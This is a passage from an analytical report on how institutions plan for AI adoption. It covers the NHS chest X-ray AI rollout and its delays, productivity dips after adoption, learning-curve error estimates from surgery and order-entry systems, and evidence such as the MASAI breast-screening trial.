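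The last domain covers how the tool and the service adapt to each other over time. Trusts expected to adjust the threshold at which the AI flags a scan as abnormal, partly to keep the demand for CT scans manageable. The evaluators could not track this because so few trusts had started using the tool. One network lead feared that a slow introduction would use up much of a two-year contract.

A team that used NASSS as a checklist in June 2023 would have had good reason to doubt a December launch. But the framework doesn't estimate how long problems will take to solve or how much each domain matters. Nearly every domain caused trouble here, so NHS England could not have used the framework alone to decide which problem to tackle first. Ramsay and colleagues also found that most of the obstacles were familiar from other health innovations, digital or otherwise, so older projects can give forecasters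 some guidance.

### What the programme has achieved

The tools did reach a large part of the health service. Civil Service World's *Healing 'pilotitis'* (2026), written by the consultancy KPMG from an interview with NHS England's head of AI diagnostics, reports that 64 trusts now have them and that they support one in three chest X-rays in England. The original target was 40 to 50 trusts. NHS England counts 64 trusts in the programme, while the evaluators count 66. The time to report an abnormal X-ray fell from about eight days to four, and the time for all X-rays fell from five days to four. In June 2026 the government committed another £20 million to bring the tools to every trust by 2029.

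The official figures may overstate the gain. The UK government's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* credits the tools with a faster diagnosis or all-clear for more than four million patients. KPMG's article, published a month later, reports that 3.2 million X-rays were reviewed with AI support. Both numbers probably count scans processed by the software rather than patients who got an answer sooner. A minister cited a fall in waiting time from eight days to four, but that applies to abnormal scans, and the overall saving is one day.

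It is also unclear how much of the saving is due to AI. Some networks reorganised their reporting or their IT at about the same time, and Ramsay and colleagues found that some of these changes were already shortening queues before the AI was switched on.

The evaluation's second phase was meant to fill the gap left by the first. In *Mixed-methods Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Diagnostics (Phase 2)*, Ramsay, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues (2025) planned to study live use in depth at three trusts and in less depth at up to nine others. The evaluators reported their main results in the Nuffield Trust interview in March 2026. Where they could measure it, the AI prioritised about 90% of the images that were highly suspicious for cancer, and suspected cancers were more likely than less urgent scans to be reported within 24 hours. Staff liked the tools and valued them as a second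 pair of eyes. Similarly, Phillips calls the results of one trust's first year "phenomenal" in *How AI is revolutionising chest X-ray at the Royal Surrey*.

Other results were less clear. The number of people sent for follow-up rose in some trusts and fell in others, and the evaluators could not say why. Total costs were lower than in the period just before deployment. Health was slightly better, but the gain was negligible in quality-adjusted life years (years of life weighted by how healthy they are). The cost figures have gaps because trusts had to work out much of their spending afterwards.

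### Was the delay waste or preparation?

Some of the time spent clearly made the tools safer to use. During its hazard assessment, one trust found that anyone with access to the imaging system could open the AI's results, trained or not. It decided to keep a formal log of who had completed the training, but recognised that this would be much harder to manage in an emergency department, where more people use the system and staff change more often. With a December launch, these problems might have been discovered only after the tools were in use on patients.

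The time spent before the contracts is harder to defend. Sixteen suppliers bid, and although each network in the study ran its own competition, they all ended up choosing between the same two. They judged the bids largely on documents and presentations, though panel members thought seeing the tools run on their own systems would have helped. Nobody learned how the software would behave on local scans from dealing with legal disputes and duplicated contracts. Ramsay and colleagues suggest that the NHS consider buying such tools nationally, which would free local staff to work on deployment. However, a single choice might suit some trusts badly.

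Even necessary checks involved some avoidable waiting. One trust's clinical safety officer joined an extended project meeting and reviewed the hazard documents there, which sped up approval without removing the check.

How much patients lost in the meantime depends on how much the AI would have helped them. The best evidence is a randomised trial at five NHS trusts, which Woznitza, Smith and colleagues published in March 2026 as *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*. It covered 93,326 X-rays requested by family doctors and switched AI prioritisation on or off at random by day. With prioritisation, the median time to a radiologist's report fell from 47 hours to 34. The median time to a CT scan was 53 days either way, and the median time to a cancer diagnosis was 44 days with prioritisation and 46 without, a difference that could easily be chance. The main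 delays came after the report, in steps such as waiting for CT appointments and clinic slots. If the national programme worked in the same way, patients lost little by waiting for AI prioritisation.

They may have lost more by waiting for a second reading. The AI's reading was available in both halves of the trial, so comparing them cannot show how much it helps. But of the 558 people found to have lung cancer, 53 had X-rays that the AI had flagged and the radiologist's report had not. UCLH gives their median wait for a diagnosis as 106 days, against 38 days when both had flagged something. Some of the 53 could perhaps have started treatment months earlier.

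But catching such cases takes a lot of work. The AI and the radiologists disagreed on about 28,000 X-rays, 30% of the total, and experts who reviewed the disagreements found something that needed action in roughly a quarter of them. A hospital that switched the tool on before it had staff to look into disagreements might not have acted on the tool's flags.

So part of the delay was wasted, and some of the preparation that patients needed never happened. The evaluators saw better results in trusts without major shortages of CT capacity, and were surprised by how poorly equipped many trusts were to monitor the tools. Funding decisions had apparently not considered whether sites could do this monitoring. Checking CT capacity and data links before starting a tender would have been a better use of those months than further rounds of scoring.

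### Forecasting from similar projects

A team with a complete task list can still commit the planning fallacy by being too optimistic about how long every item will take. In reference-class forecasting, the team instead chooses a group of comparable projects, finds out how long each one took, and notes the time by which half of them, or four-fifths, had finished. It adjusts that figure only where it has evidence that its own project is different.

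Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies why large projects overrun, developed the method for practical use. In *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think* (2011), he and Alexander Budzier examined 1,471 IT projects. The average cost overrun was 27%, which a cautious budget might absorb. But one in six went over budget by 200% on average and over schedule by almost 70%. A planner who knows only the average will miss that risk, so the method uses the whole spread of outcomes.

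A forecast based on IT projects in general would still have been too optimistic for the chest-scan programme. NHS England allowed about six months from the announcement to live use. Adding 70%, as in Flyvbjerg and Budzier's bad cases, gives about ten months, when the first trusts were only just going live. The six months may have been a deadline rather than an estimate. One project manager told the evaluators that the work felt rushed because the tools had to be in place for the winter. When the original plan is a deadline of this kind, comparing actual durations is safer than comparing percentage overruns.

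For a hospital that wants a similar tool, the programme itself is a closer reference class. After 17 months, in November 2024, 24 of the 66 trusts were live (36%). After 24 months, 43 were (65%). The halfway point is the 33rd trust, and if trusts went live at a steady rate between those two dates, it did so after about:

17 + 7 × (33 − 24) / (43 − 24) ≈ 20 months

A hospital that accepts an even chance of being on time should therefore plan for 20 months, more than three times what NHS England allowed. For a four-in-five chance, it should plan for as long as the 53rd trust took, and that trust was still not live at 24 months. At the same steady rate, the trust would have gone live at about 28 months, but it could well have taken longer, since the trusts that finish last tend to have the hardest problems.

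The calculation has to include the 23 unfinished trusts. Among the 43 that were live by June 2025, the median time taken was less than 17 months. A manager who called only hospitals already using the tool would miss the unfinished trusts and forecast too short a time.

These figures run from the announcement of the fund, so they include the time networks spent getting organised and choosing a supplier. For a hospital that has already signed a contract, the time from signing is more relevant. In the three closely studied networks, trusts went live between two and nine months after signing, although NHS England had allowed one month.

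All 66 trusts shared a deadline, a funding scheme and a small group of suppliers, so they are much weaker evidence than 66 separate projects would be. A hospital starting now can reuse specifications and safety documents that the first trusts had to write from scratch, so it could reasonably shorten the forecast a little, unless it has several incompatible IT systems and no project manager. The government's new target of 2029 gives the remaining trusts at least two and a half years, much closer to the time the first group needed.

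## Budgeting for a fall in performance before a gain

An institution that knows roughly when its AI system will go live must still decide how much work it can promise for the months afterwards. Performance may fall during those months, and a budget that counts savings from the first day assumes that it will not. Staff may be building skills and procedures that never appear in the accounts, which makes the institution look less productive than it is. Or the institution may actually get worse at its work for a while, in which case it needs spare capacity and closer checking.

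### Assets that the accounts miss

Factories took a generation to benefit from electricity, because owners had to rethink their layouts. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, working paper 2018, journal article 2021) offers a general explanation for such delays. A firm that adopts a technology as broad as electricity or AI has to train people, redesign its processes and give its managers time to gain experience. The resulting skills and processes are assets, but they don't appear on balance sheets. While staff are building these assets, they produce less of what the firm normally counts, so productivity seems to fall. Later the assets help to produce ordinary output, and productivity seems to rise by more than it really has, because the accounts never recorded the investment behind the gain.

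Suppose a benefits office has ten caseworkers who close 1,000 cases a month. For six months, they spend a fifth of their time on training and rewriting procedures for a new AI system. The office closes 800 cases a month, so its measured productivity drops by 20%, although everyone is working as well as before. The caseworkers then return to full-time casework and close 1,150 cases a month. Measured productivity is now 15% above its old level, but part of that gain comes from the six months of preparation. A manager who credits all of it to the software will expect the next office to get the same gain just by buying the software.

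Economists usually measure productivity growth as whatever growth is left over after they have counted the inputs:

g_A = g_Y − s_K g_K − s_N g_N

Here g_Y is the growth of output, g_K and g_N are the growth of capital and labour, and s_K and s_N are their shares of income. Hidden assets distort the leftover g_A in two ways. Building them is output that nobody counts, which makes g_A too low. Using them is an input that nobody counts, which makes it too high. For one type of equipment or software, the net error is:

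true growth − measured growth = (λ/z − 1) × (zI/Y) × (g_I − g_K)

A unit of software costs z and is worth λ once it is installed and people know how to use it, so each pound of visible spending comes with λ/z − 1 pounds of hidden investment. As a share of output, visible spending is zI/Y. It grows at rate g_I, and the accumulated stock grows at rate g_K.

Suppose every £1 spent on software requires another £3 of training and redesign, and software spending is 2% of output. Early on, spending grows by 40% a year and the stock of software by 10%, a gap of 30 percentage points. The error is 3 × 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.018, so measured growth is 1.8 percentage points too low. Some years later, spending grows by 5% a year and the stock by 15%. The error is now 3 × 0.02 × (−0.10) = −0.006, so measured growth is 0.6 points too high. Once spending and the stock grow at the same rate, the error disappears,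 even if the training continues.

The hidden investment can be far larger than the purchase. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2021) cite an earlier estimate that investors valued each dollar of a firm's computer capital at up to $11.80, though with a wide margin of error. Stock-market values also reflect other ways in which computer-heavy firms differ. The estimate is therefore no guide to a particular project, but it suggests that a licence fee can be a small part of the cost. They also calculated that counting the assets built around computers and software would put US productivity 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017. The effect of AI alone was small but growing.

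The model assumes that the hidden assets are worth what they cost. A training course that nobody remembers takes as many hours as a useful one but leaves no asset. Even when the investment is sound, the fall in performance still harms the people an institution serves. The benefits office in the example closed 1,200 fewer cases over six months. At 150 extra cases a month, it needs another eight months to make them up, and some applicants will have waited much longer for a decision.

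### Real losses in American factories

Adjustment cost is the output, money or staff time lost while an institution reorganises work around a new tool. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) found signs of large adjustment costs that better accounting would not remove. They worked with the US Census Bureau on surveys of manufacturers covering 2017 and 2021. The surveys covered AI used for tasks such as inspecting products with cameras, predicting when machines would need maintenance and forecasting sales. About 23% of plants used such AI in 2021.

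In a simple comparison of some 28,500 plants, those that used more AI appeared to do better. This advantage disappeared when the researchers allowed for size and industry. When they also allowed for capital, other technology and management, a plant one standard deviation higher on their index of AI use was 1.33% less productive. (A standard deviation is a typical distance from the average plant.)

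Even 1.33% may be too small, because firms that expect to benefit from AI are more likely to adopt it. To get around this, McElheran and colleagues used an instrumental variable, which is something that changes how much AI a plant uses but should not affect its productivity in any other way. They chose whether the plant reported a lack of AI expertise as a barrier. Plants that did not report one used 0.083 standard deviations more AI and produced about 6% less value with the same number of workers. If AI explains the whole difference, the effect of a full standard deviation, on a logarithmic scale, is:

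−0.064 / 0.083 ≈ −0.77

Controlling for buildings and machinery as well brings this down to −0.587, or a 44% loss of productivity. This figure is scaled up from a much smaller difference between plants, and its standard error is compatible with a loss of about 13% to 65%.

The estimate also applies only to marginal adopters, the plants that took up AI because they had the expertise and would not have done so otherwise. They made up about 3% of the sample and were 60% less likely than the average plant to be highly digitised, so they probably had less good data for the AI to work with. The estimate leaves out firms that would have adopted AI anyway, which are the most likely to gain early. In MIT Sloan's *The 'productivity paradox' of AI adoption in manufacturing firms*, McElheran says firms that had already gone digital have a much easier time. A hospital with scattered records that buys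 a system because one keen doctor knows how to run it may have more in common with the marginal plants than with those firms.

The method fails if plants with AI expertise were less productive for some reason other than AI use. McElheran and colleagues checked small-batch workshops and single-plant firms, two groups in which expertise made no difference to AI use. Expertise made no clear difference to productivity there either, which is reassuring but does not rule out another reason.

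Other changes in the plants suggest real disruption. Stocks of half-finished goods rose in plants where AI use rose, even though the industry tries hard to keep them low. These plants also bought more robots and employed fewer people.

The evidence of recovery comes from about 55,000 manufacturing firms. Between 2012 and 2017, firms lost about 2% of their productivity for each standard deviation of AI use. Those that used more AI in 2017 then grew faster up to 2021. Each standard deviation was associated with 0.8% more growth in employment, while employment across the sector fell by 1.5%. Revenue per worker grew by only about 0.3% more. Although this is a different measure from the one that fell by 2%, these figures are weak grounds for concluding that the average adopter had made up its loss by 2021.

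The recovery figures also include only firms that were still operating in 2021. If adopting AI helped put some firms out of business, their losses are missing and the later growth looks better than it was. McElheran and colleagues acknowledge that their long-term estimates are probably too favourable. They do not know the exact year each firm adopted AI, so they cannot tell a manager how long to expect the dip to last.

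### What older plants stopped doing

Most of the damage was in plants at least 25 years old, where the instrumental-variable estimate is a loss of 68%. Older plants that used more AI also gave up management practices that had served them well. In particular, ordinary workers took less part in reviewing performance figures, and fewer of them knew the production targets.

McElheran and colleagues use an earlier study of a car plant to show what such practices can do. Workers wrote problems on whiteboards as they found them, and managers used the notes to fix faults that only people on the line would have noticed. A plant that replaces some of those people with a monitoring system, or stops asking them, loses that information. This is an interpretation, because the surveys do not record why plants gave up the practices.

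The researchers estimated the resulting productivity loss by combining the fall in management practices, 0.83 standard deviations, with the results of an experiment in Indian factories. They got 32%, or about half of the 68%. That fraction is uncertain, since the April 2025 version of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* put it at about one-third. Losses also compound, so a plant that has lost 32% of its productivity must lose more than half of what remains to end up 68% down. By this calculation, the abandoned practices account for the smaller part of the loss.

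An institution cannot change its age, but it can act on this part of the loss. It can list the meetings, reviews and handovers through which staff currently notice problems, and decide before the change which ones it must keep.

### The same kind of tool in two Beijing hospitals

There is much less evidence of this kind from hospitals. *Measuring the Impact of AI on Report-Drafting Efficiency in Chest Computed Tomography* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines 185,044 CT reports by 74 radiologists at two large Beijing hospitals. Both had introduced AI that finds and measures lung nodules, small growths that are occasionally cancer. The study compares how long junior radiologists took to draft reports on chest scans, which the AI analysed, and on scans of other parts of the body, which it did not. The other scans show how drafting times would probably have changed without AI.

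| | Before AI | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anzhen, chest scans | 9.22 min | 8.46 min | 6.63 min |
| Anzhen, other scans | 7.36 min | 7.30 min | 7.39 min |
| Changgung, chest scans | 6.09 min | 7.18 min | no data |
| Changgung, other scans | 7.70 min | 7.90 min | no data |

At Anzhen, AI saved an estimated 0.70 minutes per report in the first year and 2.66 in the second. At Changgung, drafting took 0.90 minutes longer with AI, but this could be chance, and the figures cover only September 2021 to March 2022. Anzhen had no measured dip, and nobody knows if Changgung recovered, so we can't treat the two results as the dip and recovery of a single J-curve.

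Liu and colleagues also report a slowdown of 0.86 minutes when the hospitals' data are combined, which is statistically significant but probably misleading. Before AI, 79% of the chest reports came from Changgung, where drafting was quick, and afterwards 75% came from Anzhen, where drafting had always taken longer. AI looks slower in the combined data partly because of this change in the mix of reports.

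The study could also have missed a short dip. The software took about a month to install and another three to run smoothly, and the researchers left most of that time out of their analysis. They suggest that Anzhen adapted better because its radiologists were more experienced, but the effect of AI did not differ significantly between junior and senior radiologists. The pandemic may also have changed the mix of chest scans.

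Faster drafts were not always more accurate. The same team's earlier study, *Enhancing Diagnostic Accuracy of Lung Nodules in Chest Computed Tomography* (2025), compared junior radiologists' drafts with their seniors' final reports for 12,889 patients. At Anzhen, the share of nodules that juniors missed fell from 8.4% to 5.2% after AI was introduced, but their false-positive rate rose from 2.4% to 9.8%. False positives peaked at 13.3% in the second year, when drafting was fastest. Seniors corrected the nodule findings in 4.7% of drafts before AI, 8.4% in the second year and 6.1% in the third.

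A manager who tracked only drafting time would have seen steady improvement, while senior radiologists had more to correct. The senior radiologists could also see the AI's findings, which may have changed what they counted as a correct report. But if Anzhen had cut back on senior review because of the time saved in the second year, more false alarms would probably have reached patients.

### How a dip could harm people

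None of these studies measured whether safety fell. The factory data cover productivity, and the Beijing study did not follow patients to see if they came to harm. A fall in safety is still plausible, because an institution that reorganises its work around a new tool may drop some routines that catch errors.

A simple formula shows why this matters:

errors that reach people = errors made × share not caught

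Suppose staff make 20 errors in every 1,000 cases and their reviews catch 80% of them, so four get through. A new AI system halves the errors to ten, but the team stops holding its weekly case review and catches only half of them, so five get through. People are slightly worse off even though the new system makes fewer errors. These numbers are invented, and no study has measured both parts of the formula through a deployment.

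The two children's hospitals that installed the same order-entry system fit this account loosely, since deaths did not rise at the one that kept its doctors and nurses talking face to face. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) argues that software teams are in a similar position because they have adopted AI tools faster than they have built checking and governance, though it does not measure the gap.

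Managers who expect an immediate gain from AI may make the fall in performance worse by cutting spare staff time just as it is needed. A hospital or a court relies on that time to absorb disruption, because it can't let half-finished goods pile up as a factory can. Without it, people wait longer and staff hurry, and checking is easy to put off when staff are busy. Public agencies that cut staff in anticipation of AI savings run the same risk. McElheran and colleagues mention the Swedish firm Klarna, which replaced many employees with chatbots and had to hire people back because the quality was poor.

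### Is there a dip with generative AI?

The factory surveys predate ChatGPT, and newer tools may be easier to adopt because a chatbot needs no sensors or rebuilt production line. Most of the company evidence from 2026 shows no dip on average, though much of it concerns fairly light use.

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 financial executives, mostly in the US, for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*. Their answers imply that AI raised revenue per worker by about 0.6% in 2025. When asked directly about productivity, the executives put the gain at 1.8%, according to the *AI Survey Appendix*. Baslandze and colleagues think the difference probably reflects revenue still to come, as the J-curve would predict. The executives could equally be overestimating the gain, as programmers did in METR's trial. The median firm planned to spend only $35,000 on AI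 in 2026, and most spending went on items such as subscriptions and training. Buying a few subscriptions involves very little reorganisation, so it causes little disruption.

*Firm Data on AI* (2026) reports on a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firms over three years. Executives who used AI themselves averaged 1.5 hours a week.

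Evidence from company accounts is more mixed. *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes* (Rice and Guerrini, 2026) used a language model to search the earnings calls of 13,331 listed companies for signs that they were using AI. Before ChatGPT, growth in revenue per employee was about 1.5 percentage points a year lower at adopters than at similar firms. Since then it has been about 1.6 points higher, though the evidence for the rise is weak. Hiring has also slowed, which by itself raises revenue per employee. The later period includes firms that adopted AI before ChatGPT and may already have recovered from an initial fall in performance, so the change does not prove that generative AI avoids such a fall.

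In *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, Babina, He and Jiang (2026) found a similar change. Investment in AI was associated with productivity growth in recent years but not over the previous decade. They trace the gains to firm-specific knowledge that people build up by doing the work. That fits the J-curve model well, although firms that were improving anyway may also have invested more in AI.

One paper, *The Innovation Tax* (Kikuchi, 2026), estimates a large dip of 4.3 percentage points in US banks' return on equity, but it counts a bank as an adopter if its regulatory filings mentioned generative AI, which is a poor measure of use.

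An institution that gives staff a chatbot for occasional drafting can therefore reasonably leave a dip in performance out of its budget. The risk of a dip is greater when a system changes who does what, as Duke's sepsis alert did. No study cited here compares light and deep adoption of the same tool, so the size of the difference is unknown.

### What the budget should contain

For a system that changes how people work, a budget needs at least five lines besides the price of the software.

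| Budget line | What it pays for | When the money can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Training, new procedures, safety paperwork, and cover for the staff who do this work | When procedures have stopped changing |
| Lower output | Overtime, temporary staff or fewer bookings | When output per person is back at its old level |
| Existing checks | Case reviews, audits and handovers, even if the tool seems to make them unnecessary | When staff have shown that the new process catches the same errors |
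| Senior review | Extra corrections to work done with the tool | When the correction rate is back to normal |
| Measurement | Figures on speed and errors, starting before launch | Not while the tool is in use |

The size of each budget line depends on the institution. A radiology department could take the first-year results in Beijing as a rough range, since drafting was about 8% faster at Anzhen and 15% slower at Changgung. It would then arrange cover for the slower case, which costs little if the cover isn't needed. If older institutions with many informal routines resemble the older factories, they should set aside more.

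A group of hospitals or offices may also want to pay centrally for the first site to adopt AI. McElheran and colleagues estimate that plants without AI became more productive when other plants in the same firm adopted it. This estimate uses the same method as the 44% figure and is no more certain, but it suggests that other sites can benefit while the first one bears the cost. If the first site has to cover the whole loss from its own budget, its managers have good reason to cut corners or refuse to adopt AI.

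An institution should leave savings out of its budget until someone has measured them. If it plans to reduce staff, it can wait until speed and errors have both been better than before for several months. Waiting delays the financial benefit, and an institution already short of money may not be able to afford that. It could then start with fewer teams, so that the dip affects less of its work at once.

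The J-curve can also become an excuse. In its early months, a temporary dip looks like the start of a permanent decline, and a supplier or project manager can always say that the gains are about to arrive. Before launch, the institution should write down the worst error rate it will tolerate and the date by which performance must return to its old level. If the system exceeds that error rate or misses that date, the institution should pause it and find out why before spending any more.

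## Setting the pace: harm while staff learn and harm from waiting

An institution that has budgeted for a dip still has to decide how many people should start using the tool, and how soon. If everyone starts at once, beginners handle all the cases, but holding back a good tool means staff go on making errors the tool would have prevented. Managers can roughly estimate both kinds of harm, and a slower rollout isn't always safer.

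### Adding up the errors of a learning period

A learning curve often takes roughly this form:

e(n) = e∞ + (e₁ − e∞) n^−b

Here e(n) is the error rate on a user's nth case, e₁ is the rate on the first case, and e∞ is the rate the user approaches with practice. The exponent b sets how fast the user learns. With b = 0.5, the gap between the user's error rate and e∞ halves each time the number of cases quadruples.

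To find the extra errors, subtract the old error rate from e(n) for each case and add up the differences:

extra errors per user by case N = [e(1) − e_old] + [e(2) − e_old] + … + [e(N) − e_old]

All the numbers in this example are invented. Staff using the old method make errors in 1.5% of cases. With a new AI tool, their error rate starts at 3% and falls towards 1%, with b = 0.5. It is 2% on the fourth case and 1.5% on the 16th, the same as with the old method. By then each user has made about 0.053 more errors than with the old method, or about 11 extra errors for 200 users.

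The total of extra errors is highest at case 16, when a manager might mistakenly think staff have already made up for them. Staff start making up for them at case 17, but slowly, because each case is only slightly safer than before. The total returns to zero at about case 53. By case 100, the 200 users have made about 26 fewer errors than they would have with the old method.

To work out how much harm the errors do, the institution has to estimate how many of them hurt somebody. If one in ten does, the 11 extra errors hurt about one person. Serious and minor errors need separate estimates, because a new tool may make one kind rarer and the other more common.

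Three common events change the total a good deal:

| Change to the example | Effect on the 200 users |
|---|---|
| Everyone leaves after 40 cases and a beginner takes over | About 5 extra errors for every group of 200 |
| A model update puts experienced users back to their case-4 error rate | About 35 more cases to make up for the setback |
| A supervisor catches half the errors in each user's first five cases | About 11 errors caught, which cancels the extra ones |

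Staff turnover can leave an institution permanently worse off with a new tool, even if the tool is better than the old method. This could happen at a teaching hospital whose junior doctors move on every few months, though the estimate is too harsh if beginners would also have needed time to learn the old method. Updates can have the same effect. If each update sets users back this far, and updates arrive more often than every 35 cases, users never come out ahead unless the updates also improve the tool.

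The supervision in the table takes 1,000 checks and works best at the very start. Checking cases 6 to 10 instead would catch about nine errors. But the supervisor has to know the tool, and nobody knows it on launch day.

The result also depends heavily on b, which nobody knows in advance. Users match the old error rate at case:

n = [(e₁ − e∞) / (e_old − e∞)]^(1/b)

With b = 0.5 this is 4², or 16. With b = 0.3 it is about 102, and the 200 users make about 40 extra errors by that point instead of 11. An institution should therefore run the calculation with several values and replace them with its own figures as soon as the first users have handled enough cases.

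### Surgeons' first keyhole operations

Around 1990, surgeons injured some patients while learning a new way to remove gallbladders, keyhole surgery. The surgeon works with long instruments while watching a flat video image, and cannot feel the tissue. A surgeon can mistake the main bile duct for the smaller duct that leads to the gallbladder and seriously injure the patient by damaging it. According to *The Revolution in Surgery That Saves Millions of Lives*, this happened in fewer than 0.2% of open operations but in 0.5% to 1.5% of keyhole operations in the early 1990s. Most surgeons had learned the technique on a course of one to three days and then operated without structured supervision.

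Moore and Bennett (1995), in *The learning curve for laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, examined 8,839 keyhole gallbladder removals by 55 members of the Southern Surgeons Club. Fifteen patients had bile duct injuries, and only the surgeon's experience with the procedure significantly predicted them. Using a model, they estimated the risk of injury at 1.7% in a surgeon's first case and 0.17% in the 50th.

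If the risk keeps falling towards zero, those two points correspond to a b of about 0.59. On that curve, a surgeon matches the 0.2% rate of open surgery at about the 38th operation. A hundred surgeons would together cause about eight extra injuries before reaching that rate, and each would need about 145 operations to offset the early excess.

Fifteen injuries are too few to estimate the learning curve precisely, and the risk may never get near zero. Gibbs and Auerbach's *Learning Curves for New Procedures* cites a Belgian survey in which the injury rate was 1.3% for surgeons who had done fewer than 50 operations and 0.35% for those with more experience. If the Belgian rate stayed above the rate for open surgery, later operations never made up for the early injuries.

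Yet trials eventually showed that patients had fewer complications overall with keyhole surgery. If a hospital had counted only bile duct injuries, it might have rejected an operation that was better for most patients. But it also needed to look beyond the trials to see a risk that it could reduce.

Supervision seems to have been the best way to reduce harm while staff learn. Gibbs and Auerbach describe a Japanese study of 16 surgeons, half of whom trained with ten supervised operations and half with two observed training sessions. Over the next 21 months, major complications occurred in 0.5% of the first group's operations and 2% of the second's. The complications were few and reported by the surgeons themselves, but the difference was large.

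Experience with older methods helped less than one might expect. In another study that Gibbs and Auerbach cite, senior surgeons had about as many complications as chief residents, who had done far less surgery and took on more complex patients. Skill in one keyhole operation also did not carry over fully to the next. Surgeons with basic keyhole skills still needed 25 to 30 cases to become proficient at an operation for acid reflux. A law firm or hospital should be equally wary of assuming that staff who know one AI tool can skip the learning period for another.

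Many surgeons also did too few operations to get through the learning curve. Sheetz, Thumma and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Curve for Robotic-Assisted Cholecystectomy*, studied robot-assisted gallbladder removal in the US between 2010 and 2019. They estimated that a surgeon would need 300 to 450 operations to match the bile duct injury rate of ordinary keyhole surgery. Of the 4,443 surgeons, 87% performed fewer than ten.

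Occasional users of an AI tool could have the same problem. If the institution in the invented example splits 2,000 cases among 200 users, ten each, they make about ten more errors than with the old method. If it splits them among 20 users, 100 each, they make about three fewer. Duke gave its sepsis alert to a small group of rapid response nurses, which also built up each nurse's experience quickly.

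### Order entry in Pittsburgh, Seattle and elsewhere

The strongest warning against moving too fast comes from a children's hospital in Pittsburgh, where deaths rose after it introduced computerised order entry. In the five months after the change, 36 of the 548 children transferred there died, compared with about 15 expected at the earlier death rate. After adjusting for other differences between the children, Han and colleagues found that the odds of death were 3.28 times as high as before, with a plausible range of 1.94 to 5.55.

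We cannot attribute all of these deaths to staff learning new software, because the hospital changed much else in the same few days. *Perceived Increase in Mortality After Process and Policy Changes* (Schneider, Spooner and colleagues, 2006) points out that staff could no longer send orders before a child had arrived and been registered. The hospital also moved drug dispensing to a central pharmacy, and doctors were further from nurses while writing orders. Entering an order took longer than writing it by hand. The rollout took six days, so nobody had time to find out which change was dangerous before every ward had all of them.

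Deaths at Seattle's hospital did not rise in its own first five months. Del Beccaro and colleagues found that, over 13 months, the death rate in intensive care fell from 4.22% to 3.46%, and the rate among transferred children fell from 9.6% to 6.29%. Neither fall was statistically significant, and the study included only 284 transferred children. But a rise as steep as Pittsburgh's would have been obvious even in a group that small.

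A larger study suggests that Pittsburgh was unusual. Barnett, Mehrotra and Jena (2016) compared 17 US hospitals, in the 90 days before and after they introduced electronic records, with 399 others in the same regions. The patients were on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65. Deaths within 30 days of admission rose from 6.74% to 7.15% at the 17 hospitals, but deaths, safety problems and readmissions did not change significantly relative to the other hospitals.

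All 17 hospitals had switched in a single day, because Barnett and colleagues excluded staggered rollouts, according to NEJM Journal Watch. So even an abrupt change need not cause a detectable rise in deaths. But 17 hospitals are too few to rule out a small rise, and one hospital could have done badly without changing the average much. Hospitals that struggle may also be missing from the wider literature. *Transitioning from One Electronic Health Record to Another*, a review of 40 publications, found that most came from single sites that had adopted early and had strong research resources.

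### The case for moving quickly

Waiting can also lead to deaths. When Stanford's children's hospital introduced order entry in 2007, its death rate fell by 20%. Lucile Packard Children's Hospital Stanford's *Stanford/Packard Study Shows For First Time Decrease In Mortality* (2010) estimates that 36 fewer children died over 18 months. If order entry caused the whole drop, each month of delay would have meant two more deaths. However, the hospital was also creating rapid response teams and changing its intensive-care staffing, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop was due to the software, just as it is hard to tell whether software caused the deaths in Pittsburgh.

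The evidence for AI in breast screening is now better than that. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI sorted mammograms into those needing one reader and those needing two, and marked suspicious areas. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, and false alarms were equally common. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* adds that radiologists' reading work fell by 44%.

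By the trial's figures, screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. A programme that screens 100,000 women a year would therefore find about 140 fewer cancers for each year it put off using AI. The harm from waiting would be smaller than that number suggests, because doctors would find some of these cancers later and still treat them successfully, and others might never have made the women ill.

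Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds after a clear result, are a better guide to harm. They fell from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000 women, or about 21 fewer per 100,000. ecancer reports this as a 12% reduction, but the results are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. They met the researchers' goal of showing that AI would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%.

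So women screened with AI were not much worse off, and may have been considerably better off. These averages presumably include any errors the radiologists made while getting used to the system. A screening programme that resembles Sweden's and is short of radiologists has a strong case for adopting AI soon. The trial is a weaker guide for a programme in which one radiologist reads every mammogram, because there is no second reader for the AI to replace.

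The potential gain from AI that diagnoses patients is larger and much less certain. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) accompanied a paper in *Science* on MAI-DxO, a system that simulates a panel of medical experts. The simulated experts decide what to ask the patient and which tests to order, then revise the diagnosis as results come in. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 complex cases. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

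If that 33-point gap held in a real emergency department, a hospital that waited a year to prepare would allow many avoidable wrong diagnoses. Even a tenth of the gap would mean about three more correct diagnoses for every 100 patients, which could outweigh many of the mistakes staff make while learning to use the system. KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that the system's tests also cost less than those the doctors ordered.

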